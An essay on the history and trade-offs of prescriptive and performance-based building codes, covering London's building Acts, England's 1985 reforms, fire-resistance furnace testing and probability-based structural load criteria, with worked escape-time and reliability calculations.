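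Few cities enacted the code as it stood. At a meeting in 1918, the National Board's expert Ira Woolson said that "about eight or nine" had done so after thirteen years (transcript reprinted in Schulte 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 187*). He said that cities took at least two years to adopt any code, and sometimes two or three times as long, because somebody on the council always objected to something in it. Cleveland's 1904 code apparently spread faster. Case Western Reserve University's *Building Code of 1904* reports that 29 cities had used it as a basis for theirs within two years. But using a code as a basis is a looser test than adopting it, and Woolson believed that the insurers' code had improved many that cities wrote for themselves.

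The insurers also spread their rules by offering lower premiums to towns that passed building codes or cleared dangerous blocks. They gave the code to schools of architecture and engineering as a textbook, and by 1918 forty schools were teaching it to more than 600 students. Woolson thought this was one of the most promising uses of the code, since the students would soon be designing and supervising buildings.

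Peter Charles Hoffer, a historian cited by Rhodes, calls the Baltimore fire the last in which a single source destroyed the core of an American city. Rhodes attributes the improvement partly to building codes, and also to electricity, better firefighting and owners who made repairs to lower their insurance premiums.

### What a prescriptive rule does well

The 1667 Act could rely on two sworn witnesses for a conviction because a wall was easy to check with a ruler. Witnesses could swear to a wall's thickness, but not that it would hold back a fire. Measuring was also fast enough for London's three surveyors to keep up. If they shared the 6,000 houses of 1668 to 1670 equally, each had about 13 a week, and they could hardly have assessed that many original designs.

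Prescriptive rules also suit small firms. A bricklayer with two labourers has no engineer to calculate loads, but he doesn't need one if he can look up the required wall thickness in a book. A 1796 edition of the London rules, *An act for regulating of buildings and party-walls* (Wellcome Collection), included plates showing the proper thickness of walls and chimneys, an index and a list of surveyors, so a builder could find out what to do and whom to ask. He also knew when he had done enough, which matters to someone who may be sued.

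A prescriptive code also doesn't require a theory of why its dimensions work. Parliament fixed the sizes of London's joists in 1667. Robert Hooke didn't publish his law relating the stretch of a spring to the load on it until 1678, and engineers took much longer to turn such laws into a method for designing floors. Waiting for such a method would have delayed London's rebuilding by decades.

Prescriptive rules can preserve what people learned from past failures. Parliament presumably banned timber inside chimney flues because carpenters had been putting it there. A carpenter who has never seen a chimney fire can follow the rule as well as one who has. This is the best answer to the claim that builders know more than lawmakers. A builder knows the site better, but the rule may draw on experience with thousands of other buildings, including many that burned down.

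Sometimes the dimension itself matters because two things have to fit together. Firefighters who rushed to Baltimore from Washington found that their hose couplings didn't fit the city's hydrants, and the adapters they improvised severely limited the water pressure. Both cities' hoses would presumably have passed a performance test at home, but the firefighters needed a common size. The 1667 Act similarly required the first builder to leave projecting bricks at the edge of the front wall so that the next house could join on.

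### What it costs

A list of approved materials leaves out anything invented later. Builders in Chicago were putting up metal-framed towers in the 1880s. London got rules for steel frames only in 1909 and for reinforced concrete in 1915, according to Harper's *The Evolution of the English Building Regulations 1840-1914* (1978). In a steel-framed building, the frame carries the load, so the outer wall can be much thinner. An owner who has to follow a table written for brick houses still pays for a thick wall and loses the floor space.

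Revision was slow partly because each change was a political act. London's 1894 Building Act replaced some thirteen Acts that had to be read together. Twenty-one years later, *The London Building Acts, with some suggested amendments*, a paper for the Concrete Institute, argued that London would soon have to consolidate its Acts again because of new amendments and court decisions, some of which had completely undone the 1894 Act's intention. Outside London, many councils failed to update their byelaws as technology changed. Ley describes a national campaign against byelaws whose bill passed the House of Lords in both 1905 and 1906 but went no further.

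Prescription also gives market power to whoever makes the prescribed material. Parliament anticipated this when it required brick in 1667, and let senior judges fix the price of bricks, tiles and lime if the makers colluded or charged too much. Price control doesn't help makers whose products aren't on the approved list. They have good reason to lobby for a place on it, and firms already on the list have reason to keep them off. A committee that decides such cases one by one may reward persistence as much as safety. Standard fire tests later replaced many approved lists, which gave makers a better way to get a product accepted than lobbying.

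The London Acts also show how a prescriptive rule can hide a lack of knowledge about safety. Neither Act states what load a wall should carry or how long it should resist a fire. Between 1667 and 1774, Parliament reduced the required thickness of a large house's front wall by half a brick. The change may have removed waste or a useful margin of safety, but the text doesn't show which. Some of the classes were also crude. A house worth £900 could need thicker walls than one of the same size worth £800, even if the difference in value came from an expensive staircase that added nothing to the heat of a fire.

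### The defenders' reply

Defenders of prescription can accept most of this and still prefer a proven method where the technology is stable and failure would be disastrous. If people have built brick houses in much the same way for a century, a better method would probably save a little money on each house, while a mistake could burn down a street. Waiting for the next revision of the code therefore sacrifices fairly little. The delay also gives a new material's faults time to appear elsewhere first, though the people living there bear the risk.

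Supporters of prescriptive rules can also point to the Hurst building. Its reputation for being "fire-proof" was a claim about how it would perform, and it was wrong. A rule requiring fire-resisting walls and doors for every lift shaft would have dealt with one of the building's weaknesses, and an inspector could have checked it quickly. England returned to a rule of this sort after the Grenfell Tower fire, when it banned combustible materials in the outer walls of tall blocks of flats.

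When thousands of builders follow the same prescribed design, insurers can count how many of the houses burn. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows how safe the design is. A one-off design has no such record, however good its calculations. An error in a prescribed design will be in every house built to it, but people are likely to notice the error and know which other houses to check.

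The case for prescribing materials and dimensions depends on new buildings resembling old ones. It is strong for the London terraced house of 1774, which builders kept repeating for decades, but much weaker for London's first steel-framed offices. Nobody had a century of fires in such buildings to learn from, and inspectors couldn't infer from the record of brick houses how a steel column would behave when hot.

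## The case for stating the result and leaving the means open

An architect who used a steel frame or a new kind of wallboard could design a safe building that a prescriptive code prohibited. A performance standard allows such a building if someone can show that the design achieves the required result. The strength of the case for performance standards depends on how many safe designs the old rules excluded and how reliably people can show that a design achieves the result.

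### England's path to the 1985 regulations

From the 1920s, British architects asked for building laws that were more flexible and clearer. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), London's building Acts used words such as "fire-resisting" and "incombustible" without an agreed meaning. In 1929 the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) pressed for standard definitions and tests, which led to British Standard 476. After London's 1938 byelaws referred to the standard, passing its test was enough to get a product accepted.

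In 1936 the Building Research Board planned to regulate only the result. The government's model byelaws of the early 1950s were more cautious, and backed their general requirements with performance standards and recipes for meeting them. A builder who followed a recipe had nothing more to prove, and one who preferred another material could rely on test results, where previously a committee would have decided.

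People then disagreed about which parts should be law. In the late 1950s RIBA and the Building Research Station, the Board's laboratory, wanted only the general requirements to be binding. They worried that technology would overtake performance standards too, which would then become as restrictive as the old byelaws. For example, a rule that a wall must last one hour in a particular furnace test lets builders choose how to make the wall, but still ties them to that test. RIBA conceded that the law might be applied inconsistently if it were completely flexible.

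The 1965 Building Regulations kept the mix of performance standards and prescriptive rules. Their fire provisions were mostly performance standards, and the regulations had no requirements on means of escape until the government amended them in 1974. Councils took longer to check plans than they had under the byelaws, and RIBA complained that the language was obscure. By 1971 the regulations had been amended seven times. Makers of new products could apply for a certificate from the Agrément Board, which began work in 1966, but ministers thought it was too slow. So a code that was partly performance-based had several of the faults that reformers usually blame on prescription.

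By the late 1970s, some types of building couldn't comply with England's building rules. *Performance-Based Building Regulatory Systems* (Meacham, 2010), which collects accounts from regulators in more than a dozen countries, describes large English shopping centres where no layout could bring everyone within the maximum permitted distance of a place of safety. The rules also didn't cover fire safety in tall buildings with atria. Some council officers looked for minor breaches and paid little attention to serious risks.

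In 1979 Michael Heseltine said he wanted a new system with as much self-regulation and as little government interference as possible, simple procedures, and no cost to the state. The 1985 regulations that followed had only four functional requirements on fire, covering means of escape and the spread of fire over internal surfaces, through the structure, and outside the building.

The technical detail moved into *Approved Documents*, official guidance that builders could follow or depart from. This guidance was very similar to the old regulations, because the government intended to change the form of the requirements more than their content. Officials hoped to update guidance more often than they could update law. But the old rules on escape routes stayed compulsory until the 1991 regulations, to give building control officers and fire brigades time to train.

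### The same change in other countries

Most of these dates come from Meacham's survey:

| Place | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 1976–78 | A joint committee proposes a common layered structure for building rules |
| England and Wales | 1985 | Functional requirements replace most technical rules |
| Sweden | 1988 | Functional requirements begin to replace prescriptive ones |
| New Zealand | 1991–92 | A national performance-based code replaces local bylaws |
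| Netherlands | 1992 | A national decree sets functional and performance requirements |
| Australia | 1997 | A national performance-based code comes into operation |
| Norway | 1997 | Technical regulations state the required performance |
| Japan | 2000 | Performance requirements join the existing specifications |
| United States | 2001 | The International Code Council, a private body, publishes a model performance code that states and cities can adopt |
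| Canada | 2005 | The model codes link every provision to a stated objective |

Canada and Japan were especially careful to keep their existing rules. Canadian officials studied the countries that had already switched and concluded that a quick conversion would be extremely disruptive. Japanese officials thought it impossible to abolish a system that builders had used for fifty years, so they kept the old specifications in the code as ready-made ways to comply.

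### The layers of a performance code

A full performance code takes a builder from a broad aim to a particular wall or floor in five steps:

1. The *objective* states what society wants from the building, such as protecting people from injury in a fire.
2. The *functional requirement* states in general words what the building must do, such as let people escape safely.
3. The *performance criterion* turns this into a number, such as the time by which everyone must be out.
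4. The *verification method* is the agreed test or calculation for checking that number.
5. The builder then either follows a *deemed-to-satisfy provision*, which is a recipe that the law already accepts, or proposes an *alternative solution* and shows that it works.

The Nordic Committee on Building Regulations' *Structure for Building Regulations* (1978) popularised this arrangement, and illustrates it with a clause about *impact sound*, the noise of footsteps and dropped objects that travels through a floor:

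| Layer | The Nordic clause, paraphrased | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Every room shall have a sound climate that is satisfactory for the users' comfort and health | Yes |
| Functional requirement | The building shall limit annoying impact sound as far as the activity in it makes necessary | Yes |
| Performance criterion | In adjoining single-family houses, the impact sound index in the neighbour's rooms shall not exceed 58 decibels, leaving aside bathrooms, storerooms and the like | Yes |
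| Verification method | Measure the sound under one international standard, in narrow bands from 100 to 3,150 hertz, and convert the results to an index under another | No |
| Deemed-to-satisfy provision | For example, 190 mm of concrete with a textile carpet, which gives 50 to 55 decibels | No |

A lower index means a quieter floor. A builder can lay the concrete and carpet, or use a timber floor and show by measurement that it stays within 58 decibels.

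The committee's list of floors also includes the same concrete with parquet, at 60 to 62 decibels, and with plastic flooring on jute felt, at 61 to 66. Both are too loud for this clause, and are presumably listed because other buildings had looser limits. A homeowner who replaces the carpet with parquet may therefore make a floor that complied break the rule.

The binding rule in a layered code can still prescribe a dimension, as the London Acts did, instead of a level of performance. In the committee's other example, the objective is that disabled people can use a building, the functional requirement is that signs must be easy to read, and the binding rule is that the lettering must be at least 12 mm high.

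England's 1985 regulations set only functional requirements. External walls must adequately resist the spread of fire, but there is no binding number comparable to the 58 decibels. In his expert report to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, *Legislation, Guidance and Enforcing Authorities Relevant to Fire Safety Measures*, Todd (2018) sees the resulting flexibility as useful, partly because the old rules were often arbitrary, but acknowledges that people can disagree about whether a design meets the objective.

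In Canada, by contrast, an alternative solution must perform at least as well as the prescriptive solution it replaces. In Australia, a designer can show either that the building meets the performance requirements or that it is at least equivalent to the prescriptive solution, under the rule reprinted in Access Canberra's *Construction Note Performance Solution Requirements*.

If an alternative design only has to be as safe as one that follows the prescriptive rule, nobody has to argue about how safe is safe enough. But someone has to know how safe the prescribed design is. For example, a concrete panel can't be called equal to a two-brick wall until someone finds out how long the wall resists fire. And if the prescriptive rule is too weak or needlessly strict, the standard for the alternative will be too.

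### A fire-escape calculation

Escape time is one of the performance criteria that Meacham lists. The hall in this example and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

A fire starts in a hall with 300 people inside. The detector takes 60 seconds to sound the alarm. People then take 90 seconds to start moving, because they look around, collect their coats and wait to see what others do. The exits are 2 metres wide in total, and 1.3 people per second can pass through each metre. That makes 2.6 people per second, so the crowd needs about 115 seconds to get through:

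60 + 90 + 300 ÷ (2 × 1.3) ≈ 265 seconds

Suppose the engineer's smoke model predicts that after 400 seconds the hall will become *untenable*, meaning too hot, toxic or smoky for people to escape. The design passes with 135 seconds to spare.

With half the exit width, the result is much tighter:

60 + 90 + 300 ÷ (1 × 1.3) ≈ 381 seconds

Only 19 seconds remain. This could easily happen, because if the 2 metres consist of two one-metre doors, a fire beside one leaves everybody using the other. A cautious official would probably look at the 381 seconds first.

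The inputs differ greatly in how well anyone can know them:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 seconds | Tests of the detector, plus a judgement about where the fire starts and how fast it grows |
| Delay before moving | 90 seconds | A judgement based on drills and past fires |
| Number of people | 300 | A limit that the owner has to enforce |
| Exit width | 2 metres | A tape measure |
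| Flow through the exit | 1.3 people per metre per second | Observations of other crowds, and a judgement that this one will behave similarly |
| Time until untenable | 400 seconds | A model of a fire that the engineer chose, and a judgement about how much smoke people can stand |

An inspector can settle the exit width in a minute. The rest depends at least partly on assumptions about the fire and the people, and small changes in those can reverse the answer:

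| Assumption | Both doors open | One door blocked |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 265 seconds | 381 seconds |
| People take 110 seconds to start moving | 285 seconds | 401 seconds |
| Flow is 1.0 person per metre per second | 300 seconds | 450 seconds |

Nobody can reliably predict a crowd's behaviour to within 20 seconds, yet with one door blocked, a 20-second difference is enough to turn a pass into a fail. Since 90 seconds and 110 seconds are both defensible, an engineer whose client wants a narrower exit has an obvious incentive to choose 90.

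Supporters of performance standards can reasonably reply that a prescriptive rule requiring 2 metres of exit for a hall of 300 people depends on the same uncertain quantities but doesn't show them. In the calculation, an official can at least point to the 90 seconds and ask for the evidence.

The calculation also lets an owner trade one safeguard against another. Suppose the hall is an old building with a single one-metre door in a stone wall that nobody wants to cut. If a spoken alarm and trained staff reduce the delay from 90 seconds to 45, the total falls from 381 seconds to 336. A rule about width would probably force the owner to close the hall or damage the wall. But the alarm needs maintenance and new staff need training, while a door stays wide without upkeep.

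All of this assumes that the engineer is honest. According to Meacham, a designer in Japan falsified structural calculations for about ten years, and builders put up around a hundred buildings before the case came to light in 2005.

### Innovation, cost, trade and explicit goals

Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, argue for performance standards in all kinds of regulated industry. Besides the usual points about firms' knowledge and new methods, they argue that a well-written performance standard leaves officials less room to favour particular firms. The history of Britain's approved lists fits this argument.

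Some cases from building support the innovation argument. English officials credit the 1985 system with many more imaginative designs and more construction done in factories. Complex buildings had previously needed special permission to depart from the rules. Under the new system, fire engineers could find solutions for them that went through the ordinary approval process.

One argument for leaving the means open is that builders will choose the cheapest one that works. But proving that a design works also costs money. If the proof costs 30,000 and the design saves 500 per flat, the builder needs 60 flats to break even. A firm that builds three houses a year should follow a prescribed method instead, and many small English builders liked the certainty of the old rules.

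Supporters argue that prescriptive rules hinder trade, because a foreign manufacturer can't easily tell what a list of dimensions is meant to achieve and so can't show that a different product achieves it. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on performance where possible. The European Union took a similar approach from 1985, setting broad "essential requirements" in law and leaving the technical detail to common standards.

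However, shared goals don't create a common market unless countries also accept the same evidence. *Comparative analysis of façade regulations in the Nordic countries* found large differences between the countries' rules, despite cooperation that began in the 1960s. European standards bodies had not yet agreed on a common way to verify how a façade performs in a fire. A manufacturer gains little from shared goals if it has to repeat an expensive test in every country.

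The most convincing argument for stating the result is probably that it makes a code's goals explicit. When Canada decided to attach objectives to its codes, nobody had stated precisely what those objectives were. Committees had to work out what each of about 6,000 sentences was for, in a project that took nearly ten years. Officials had probably been judging alternatives to some of those provisions without agreeing on their purpose.

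Knowing a rule's purpose can change what people build. Meacham gives the example of a rule that requires fire doors to close automatically. The rule doesn't mention smoke, and the closer is useless if somebody props the door open. Once the code states that the aim is to keep smoke out of the escape route, a designer can suggest magnets that hold the door open until the alarm sounds, so people have no reason to prop it open themselves.

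Many single-family houses in Sweden had damp and mould, and it was unclear how far the prescribed designs were to blame. Regulators also hoped that builders would start thinking about such problems instead of trusting that the authorities had already solved them. The results were mixed at best, since mould later appeared behind certain façades.

### How little anyone has measured

Supporters have produced far more arguments than data. Australia's account in Meacham's survey claims savings in design and construction but gives no amount. The English account describes more flexible approvals and better designs but gives no figures for money saved or injuries prevented.

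Norway's account has more numbers, but they mostly describe the period before the reform. Researchers estimated in 1994 that the industry spent about 5% of its output on repairing defects, and that 60% of defects originated before construction began. Building costs initially rose slightly after the reform, but officials couldn't separate the effects of stricter technical requirements, new procedures and a building boom.

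Norway also tested its new system on Oslo's airport, which opened in 1999. The local municipality had 15,000 people and could not have checked the plans in the old way. The authorities caused no delay, and the quality was satisfactory. But the trial mainly tested new procedures for documentation and control, and the Norwegian account attributes much of the success to the firms' professionalism. The success of a large airport operator with its own quality system is a poor guide to how a small builder will cope.

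New Zealand reported that approvals became more consistent and builders used a wider range of designs and materials, some of them cheaper, but also that thousands of owners ended up with leaking homes. Even so, Meacham's survey records no demand there for a return to a prescriptive code.

Much better evidence than this would be hard to get, because performance codes usually arrived together with other reforms. In 1979 New Zealand had more than 60 building Acts, administered by at least 19 government departments and over 300 municipal authorities. Australia replaced codes that varied between states. A builder who saves money because the same design is legal in Perth and Sydney benefits from uniformity, which a national prescriptive code would also provide. In England, the law that introduced functional requirements also let private firms compete with councils for building control.

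Comparing buildings from before and after the change doesn't help much either if most of them followed the same prescriptive rules. Suppose one building in twenty uses an alternative solution for fire safety, and the buildings are otherwise alike. Halving fire deaths in those buildings would cut the national total by 2.5%, and doubling them would raise it by 5%. Normal year-to-year variation could easily hide either change.

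An international task group on performance codes warned early on, in its final report published by Canada's National Research Council (NRC, 1997), that the cost can be high if the approach is not sound.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that performance codes made it possible to approve useful buildings that the old rules couldn't accommodate. Whether they made the average building cheaper or safer is still unknown, and supporters who say they did are relying on theory.

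### How often builders depart from the recipe

Several countries' experience suggests that most builders kept using the prescribed methods, at least at first. New Zealand turned its old bylaws and standards into approved documents with few changes, and alternative solutions took some years to become more common. In Norway, leaflets from a building research institute were in practice the main way to show compliance. Many English professionals treated the Approved Documents as law, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry saw many examples of people still doing so.

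Builders had good reason to follow the prescriptive rules, because they then didn't need to pay for an analysis or persuade an official who might never have seen the design before. Officials also had to adjust, and some English councils resisted the new system for about ten years.

In Australia, by contrast, the Housing Industry Association, a trade body for builders, reports in HIA (2023) that nearly all buildings now include at least one alternative solution, known there as a "performance solution". It says this is particularly true of buildings other than detached houses. The association was defending the practice against the suspicion that it is a way around the rules, so it had some reason to present it as normal.

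The regulator's own information isn't much more reliable. The Australian Building Codes Board explains in its *Final RIS process for development of performance solutions* that uptake of these solutions was slow at first because each case needed expert judgement. But when the board estimated how many performance solutions commercial buildings used, many respondents thought the figure was too low, according to its *Consultation RIS*.

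The two pictures are compatible. An office tower that follows the recipe for everything except one corridor that is too long still counts as a building with a performance solution. Most individual design decisions probably still follow recipes, even in Australia, but nobody seems to have counted them.

HIA also notes that many common performance solutions later became deemed-to-satisfy provisions. This could be the best use of a performance code. A large developer pays for the first analysis, other designers copy the idea, and the code's authors eventually write it into the code as a recipe that a small builder can follow without an engineer. The recipes then keep up with technology much better than London's wall tables did, and each new one is based on some practical experience.

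Stating the result and leaving the means open only works if somebody checks the early designs properly, and Australia was slow to require this. Its code didn't describe a formal process for developing a performance solution until July 2021, more than twenty years after the performance-based code began, according to ABCB's *NCC provision developing performance solutions*. A national review had found that processes and documents were inadequate and that some new buildings didn't meet the performance requirements, as ABCB's *Nationally consistent process developing performance solutions* records.

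According to HIA, the 2025 edition of Australia's code goes further and will no longer accept expert judgement for assessing performance solutions on certain structural and fire-safety matters. Even if an engineer is right that a steel column will survive a fire, the designer will need a more objective verification method or a comparison with the code's prescriptive requirements.

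## Tests and calculations that let a result be checked in advance

Engineers can check how long a building's walls and floors will withstand a fire, and how likely its beams are to fail under load, before anyone moves in. A laboratory tests fire resistance by burning a sample in a furnace. Engineers mostly calculate strength, because testing it directly would mean loading a finished building until it breaks. Neither method predicts exactly what will happen in a particular building, but codes have relied on both for decades.

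### How "fire-resisting" became measurable

In the 1870s and 1880s, American manufacturers demonstrated a "fire-proof" floor by building it on stilts and burning logs underneath, often as a public spectacle. *The Historical Narrative of the Standard Temperature–Time Heating Curve for Structures* (Gales, Chorlton and Jeanneret, 2020) reports that the manufacturers often put no load on the floor and took no measurements. A floor passed if it didn't collapse, so buyers couldn't tell which of two successful floors was better.

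The architects of the Equitable Building in Denver tested terracotta floors from three makers who each claimed to have the best one. They heated the floors to the same target temperature, with peaks of about 815°C, and ranked them by how long each took to collapse.

New York's Department of Buildings began its own floor tests in 1896, at about 1,090°C. In 1902 it lowered the average temperature to 927°C, and the engineer who had proposed the original temperature called tests at the lower one "shams and frauds" in the New York Times. Ira Woolson, who ran the tests and later promoted the insurers' building code, said he used 927°C because the city's code gave it as the approximate temperature of a burning building. But *The Historical Basis of Fire Resistance Testing* (Babrauskas and Williamson, 1978) traced the code's figure to an earlier series of furnace tests.

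In 1916 and 1917, eleven organisations of insurers, architects, engineers and testers met to agree on a national fire test, which ASTM, the American standards body, published in 1918. An earlier international scheme had classed protection as "full", "partial" or "temporary". The conference replaced these classes with ratings in hours, partly because more ratings would be easy to add later, according to the report reprinted in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 248*.

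The main novelty was a *time-temperature curve*, which sets the required furnace temperature at each moment. Earlier rules had mostly set an average temperature, but a wood-fired test hut heats up slowly, so two laboratories could follow the same rule and heat a wall quite differently. On the standard curve, the furnace reaches 927°C after an hour, and after the second hour its temperature rises by about 42°C an hour.

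To pass in 1918, a floor or partition had to meet these conditions:

- No flame comes through.
- The floor carries its design load during the fire, and carries a load again afterwards.
- The hot floor or partition withstands a jet of water from a fire hose.
- The far side of a partition stays at or below 149°C.

The last limit apparently came from a study of nine species of wood, which caught fire at between 157°C and 195°C when a flame was nearby. It therefore addressed the real danger that a hot wall could set fire to something in the next room. The first edition also included a 25% safety margin, so a one-hour rating required 75 minutes in the furnace. The next edition dropped the margin.

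Britain's standard, BS 476, followed in 1932 and adopted the American curve. It also included a test for "incombustible" materials, in which the tester heated a small sample to 750°C and watched for flames or glowing. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the larger fire-resistance tests needed a new laboratory, which an association of fire insurers built at Borehamwood, north of London.

The standard had little practical effect until London's 1938 byelaws cited it and test results began to replace the approved lists. Manufacturers with new products then no longer had to wait for the legislation to be revised. This is probably the clearest case in building of a test that made the law more open to new products while keeping the meaning of "fire-resisting" clear.

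### What an hour in the furnace means

Woolson's committee drew the curve without knowing how hot building fires were. European experimenters had already burned out whole rooms, but the committee didn't know of their work, and nobody in the United States had done the same. The committee looked at about a dozen curves from earlier furnace tests and drew an idealised version. William Robinson, who ran fire testing at Underwriters Laboratories, insisted on a faster rise in the first ten minutes because he thought fires in some buildings grew that quickly.

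Woolson said in 1918 that he had presented the curve "purely as an arbitrary curve". Gales and colleagues searched the digitised literature of the period and found nothing that justified its individual points. They suspect that the committee wanted to connect two earlier New York standards so that products that had already passed would remain acceptable.

Measurements of building fires came later. In 1922 Simon Ingberg of the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, began constructing a building for fire tests. His team filled it with office furniture and papers, set fire to them and recorded the temperatures, which could differ considerably from the curve. To avoid a separate furnace test for every kind of building, Ingberg assumed that only the area under a fire's temperature curve mattered. He called this area the fire's "severity" and argued that it depended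 on how much fuel was in the room. A code could then require more hours of fire resistance in a warehouse full of paper than in a sparsely furnished office.

The assumption had no physical basis. For example, a fire that burns at 450°C for 80 minutes has the same area under its curve as one that burns at 900°C for 40 minutes. A bare steel column would keep most of its strength in the cooler fire, because the steel can't get hotter than its surroundings, but it would probably fail in the hotter one. According to Babrauskas and Williamson, nobody questioned Ingberg's idea until the 1960s.

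A one-hour wall therefore may not last an hour in a real fire. According to the engineering guide from SFPE, the fire protection engineers' society, a real fire can be hotter, cooler, longer or shorter than the one in the furnace, depending on the fuel, the ventilation and the room. Liquid-fuel fires heat up so quickly that laboratories use a different temperature curve for them.

By ASTM's own account, the test also leaves out things that matter to people in the building, including smoke and toxic gas, the joints between walls and floors, the spread of flame across a surface, and the effect of holes for pipes and sockets unless the sample has them. A test of one length of beam doesn't give full information about another length. Gales and colleagues add that the furnace never simulates a fire cooling down, although cooling can damage the connections between beams and columns. Timber causes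 a further difficulty because a burning sample heats the furnace, so the operator has to turn down the gas to stay on the curve.

Woolson noticed in 1915 how much a product's name could mislead the public. He said it wasn't unusual for flames up to three feet long to come out around the edges of a fire door during a test, although most people would expect any fire door to keep the fire in.

BS 476 expanded to include tests of properties that the furnace test did not measure. During the Second World War, British researchers lined corridors with different wallboards to see how well they resisted incendiary bombs, which led to a test for how flame spreads over a surface. Later research found that materials with the same result in that test could behave very differently in a small model room, so another test was added in 1968. These tests measure how a material burns, not how long a wall holds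 back a fire. The misuse of such small-scale results for cladding contributed to the Grenfell disaster.

The furnace test is still useful for comparing a new kind of wall with the one it would replace, because a laboratory can put both through the same fire. The comparison is reasonably fair even if no real fire follows the test's temperature curve. The test is a weaker basis for deciding how many hours of fire resistance a building needs, since that depends on fires outside the laboratory. ASTM (2018) therefore calls the results "one factor" in predicting how a building will perform.

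### Load and strength as random quantities

A laboratory can test a wall by burning it, but most buildings are too large and too different from one another for a similar test of their strength, so structural engineers rely mainly on calculation. Until the 1960s, American codes required the stress in a beam to stay below a fixed fraction of the stress at which it would fail. If the limit was 60%, the beam had a safety factor of 5/3. Bruce Ellingwood, who later helped to replace this method, writes in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that nobody could say how likely such a beam was to fail. Engineers had chosen the safety factor using judgement and experience.

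*Structural reliability* theory treats load and strength as random quantities. Two beams from the same mill differ slightly in strength, and nobody knows exactly how much furniture or snow either will have to carry. A beam fails if its strength turns out to be less than its load. The *reliability index* is the average margin between strength and load, divided by the standard deviation of that margin, which measures how widely it varies:

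index = (average strength − average load) ÷ √(strength deviation² + load deviation²)

Suppose a beam has an average strength of 150, with a standard deviation of 15, and the largest load in its lifetime averages 90, with a standard deviation of 12. The units don't matter as long as they are the same:

(150 − 90) ÷ √(15² + 12²) = 60 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 3.1

If strength and load are independent and both follow the familiar bell curve, an index of 3.1 means a failure chance of about 1 in 1,100. In the table, average strength is always 5/3 of average load, and only the variation changes:

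| Strength deviation | Load deviation | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 3.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 | 12 | 3.8 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 15 | 30 | 1.8 | 1 in 27 |

A safety factor of 5/3 may be ample for a floor whose load hardly varies but too low for a light roof where snowfall is unpredictable. Using the same factor for both would either waste material on the floor or endanger people under the roof.

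The chance of failure is less trustworthy than the index, because it depends on extreme values that engineers rarely observe. Extreme wind speeds, for example, tend to follow a curve with a long upper tail. If the load in the first row followed that curve, with the same average and deviation, the chance of failure would rise from 1 in 1,100 to roughly 1 in 300. Engineers can allow for this when they know the shape of the curve, but often they only have enough data to estimate the average and the deviation. They then call the probability "notional", meaning that it can be used to compare designs but not to predict how many will fail.

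### How engineers chose the targets

ASCE 7-22, the current American standard for loads on buildings, sets a target index of 3.0 for ordinary buildings whose structure bends or stretches noticeably before it breaks. That means a failure chance of about 3 in 100,000 a year, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* (2022). Over 50 years that comes to roughly 1 in 700. Europe's code has long used an index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, although the two indexes depend on different assumptions about loads and strengths. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that European engineers are still discussing the target for the next generation of their codes.

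Nothing in the theory gives 3.0 as the right answer. It came from *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, which Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues wrote for the National Bureau of Standards in 1980. They took typical beams, columns and walls that complied with the existing rules, and used data on materials and loads to calculate the index for each. Some of their results were:

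| Member that complied with the older rules | Reliability index |
|---|---|
| Steel beam under floor load | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam under floor load | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam under snow load | 3.1 |
| Brick wall, inspected during construction | 7.4 |
| The same wall, not inspected | 4.7 |
| Steel beam in an earthquake, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in an earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

They then chose targets close to those they had found for common steel and concrete members: 3.0 for floor and snow loads, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. Engineers generally agreed that existing designs for the most common loads were satisfactory, and the team felt strongly that the new method should produce much the same buildings overall. The method would make safety more consistent, since some members were far safer than others for no good reason.

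Finally, the team worked backwards from the targets to a rule that an ordinary designer could use without calculating a probability. For a floor, the designer multiplies the permanent load by 1.2 and the load from people and furniture by 1.6, then adds the two. If these loads are 50 and 40, the beam's strength, reduced to allow for possible weakness in the material, must be at least 60 + 64 = 124. The theory's best value for the first multiplier was about 1.1, but the team used 1.2 because it doubted that the profession would accept anything so low.

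The rule went into the national standard in 1982, and other American codes later adopted it. So even here, where engineers can calculate performance in advance, most follow a prescriptive rule that someone else derived from a performance target.

Calculation doesn't replace inspection either. The brick walls have an index of 7.4 only if somebody checks the bricklayer's work. Without that check, the index falls to 4.7 with the same drawings.

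The targets thus depend on decades of building under older and more prescriptive rules. Those rules usually prescribed a calculation and a safety factor instead of a thickness, but like London's Acts, they set requirements for the designer without stating the risk. People lived and worked in the resulting buildings, and few of the buildings collapsed. Because of that record, the team could call an index of about 3 acceptable. If the same satisfactory beams had had a calculated index of 4, the team would presumably have set the target at 4.

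A good record shows that a design is safe enough, but not how much weaker it could safely be. Engineers mostly found that out by reducing safety margins. Ellingwood notes that safety factors generally fell over a century of formal calculation, and that the profession learned from its mistakes, often in public.

### When failures are too rare to learn from

A floor carries its own weight every day, so a serious error in the rules for floors would probably show up within a few years. An error in the rules for extreme snow could take much longer to appear. An annual failure chance of 3 in 100,000 corresponds to one failure in roughly 30,000 years, while American snow records cover well under 150 years and often less than 50. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate far beyond anything they have measured.

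The 1980 team based its multiplier for snow on the average pattern at eight places. For ASCE 7-22, engineers had 40 more years of data and calculated the load separately at nearly 8,000 places. In Baltimore, the design load for snow on the ground rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot. Little snow usually builds up there because it melts between storms, but in an unusually cold winter, snow from a few heavy storms could pile up. In Minneapolis, where heavy snow is normal and the worst winters are less exceptional, loads may fall. Some local officials, including Baltimore County's, had already required more than the national standard. In a study of snow-sensitive metal buildings in Baltimore, the correction added only about 1% to the total cost.

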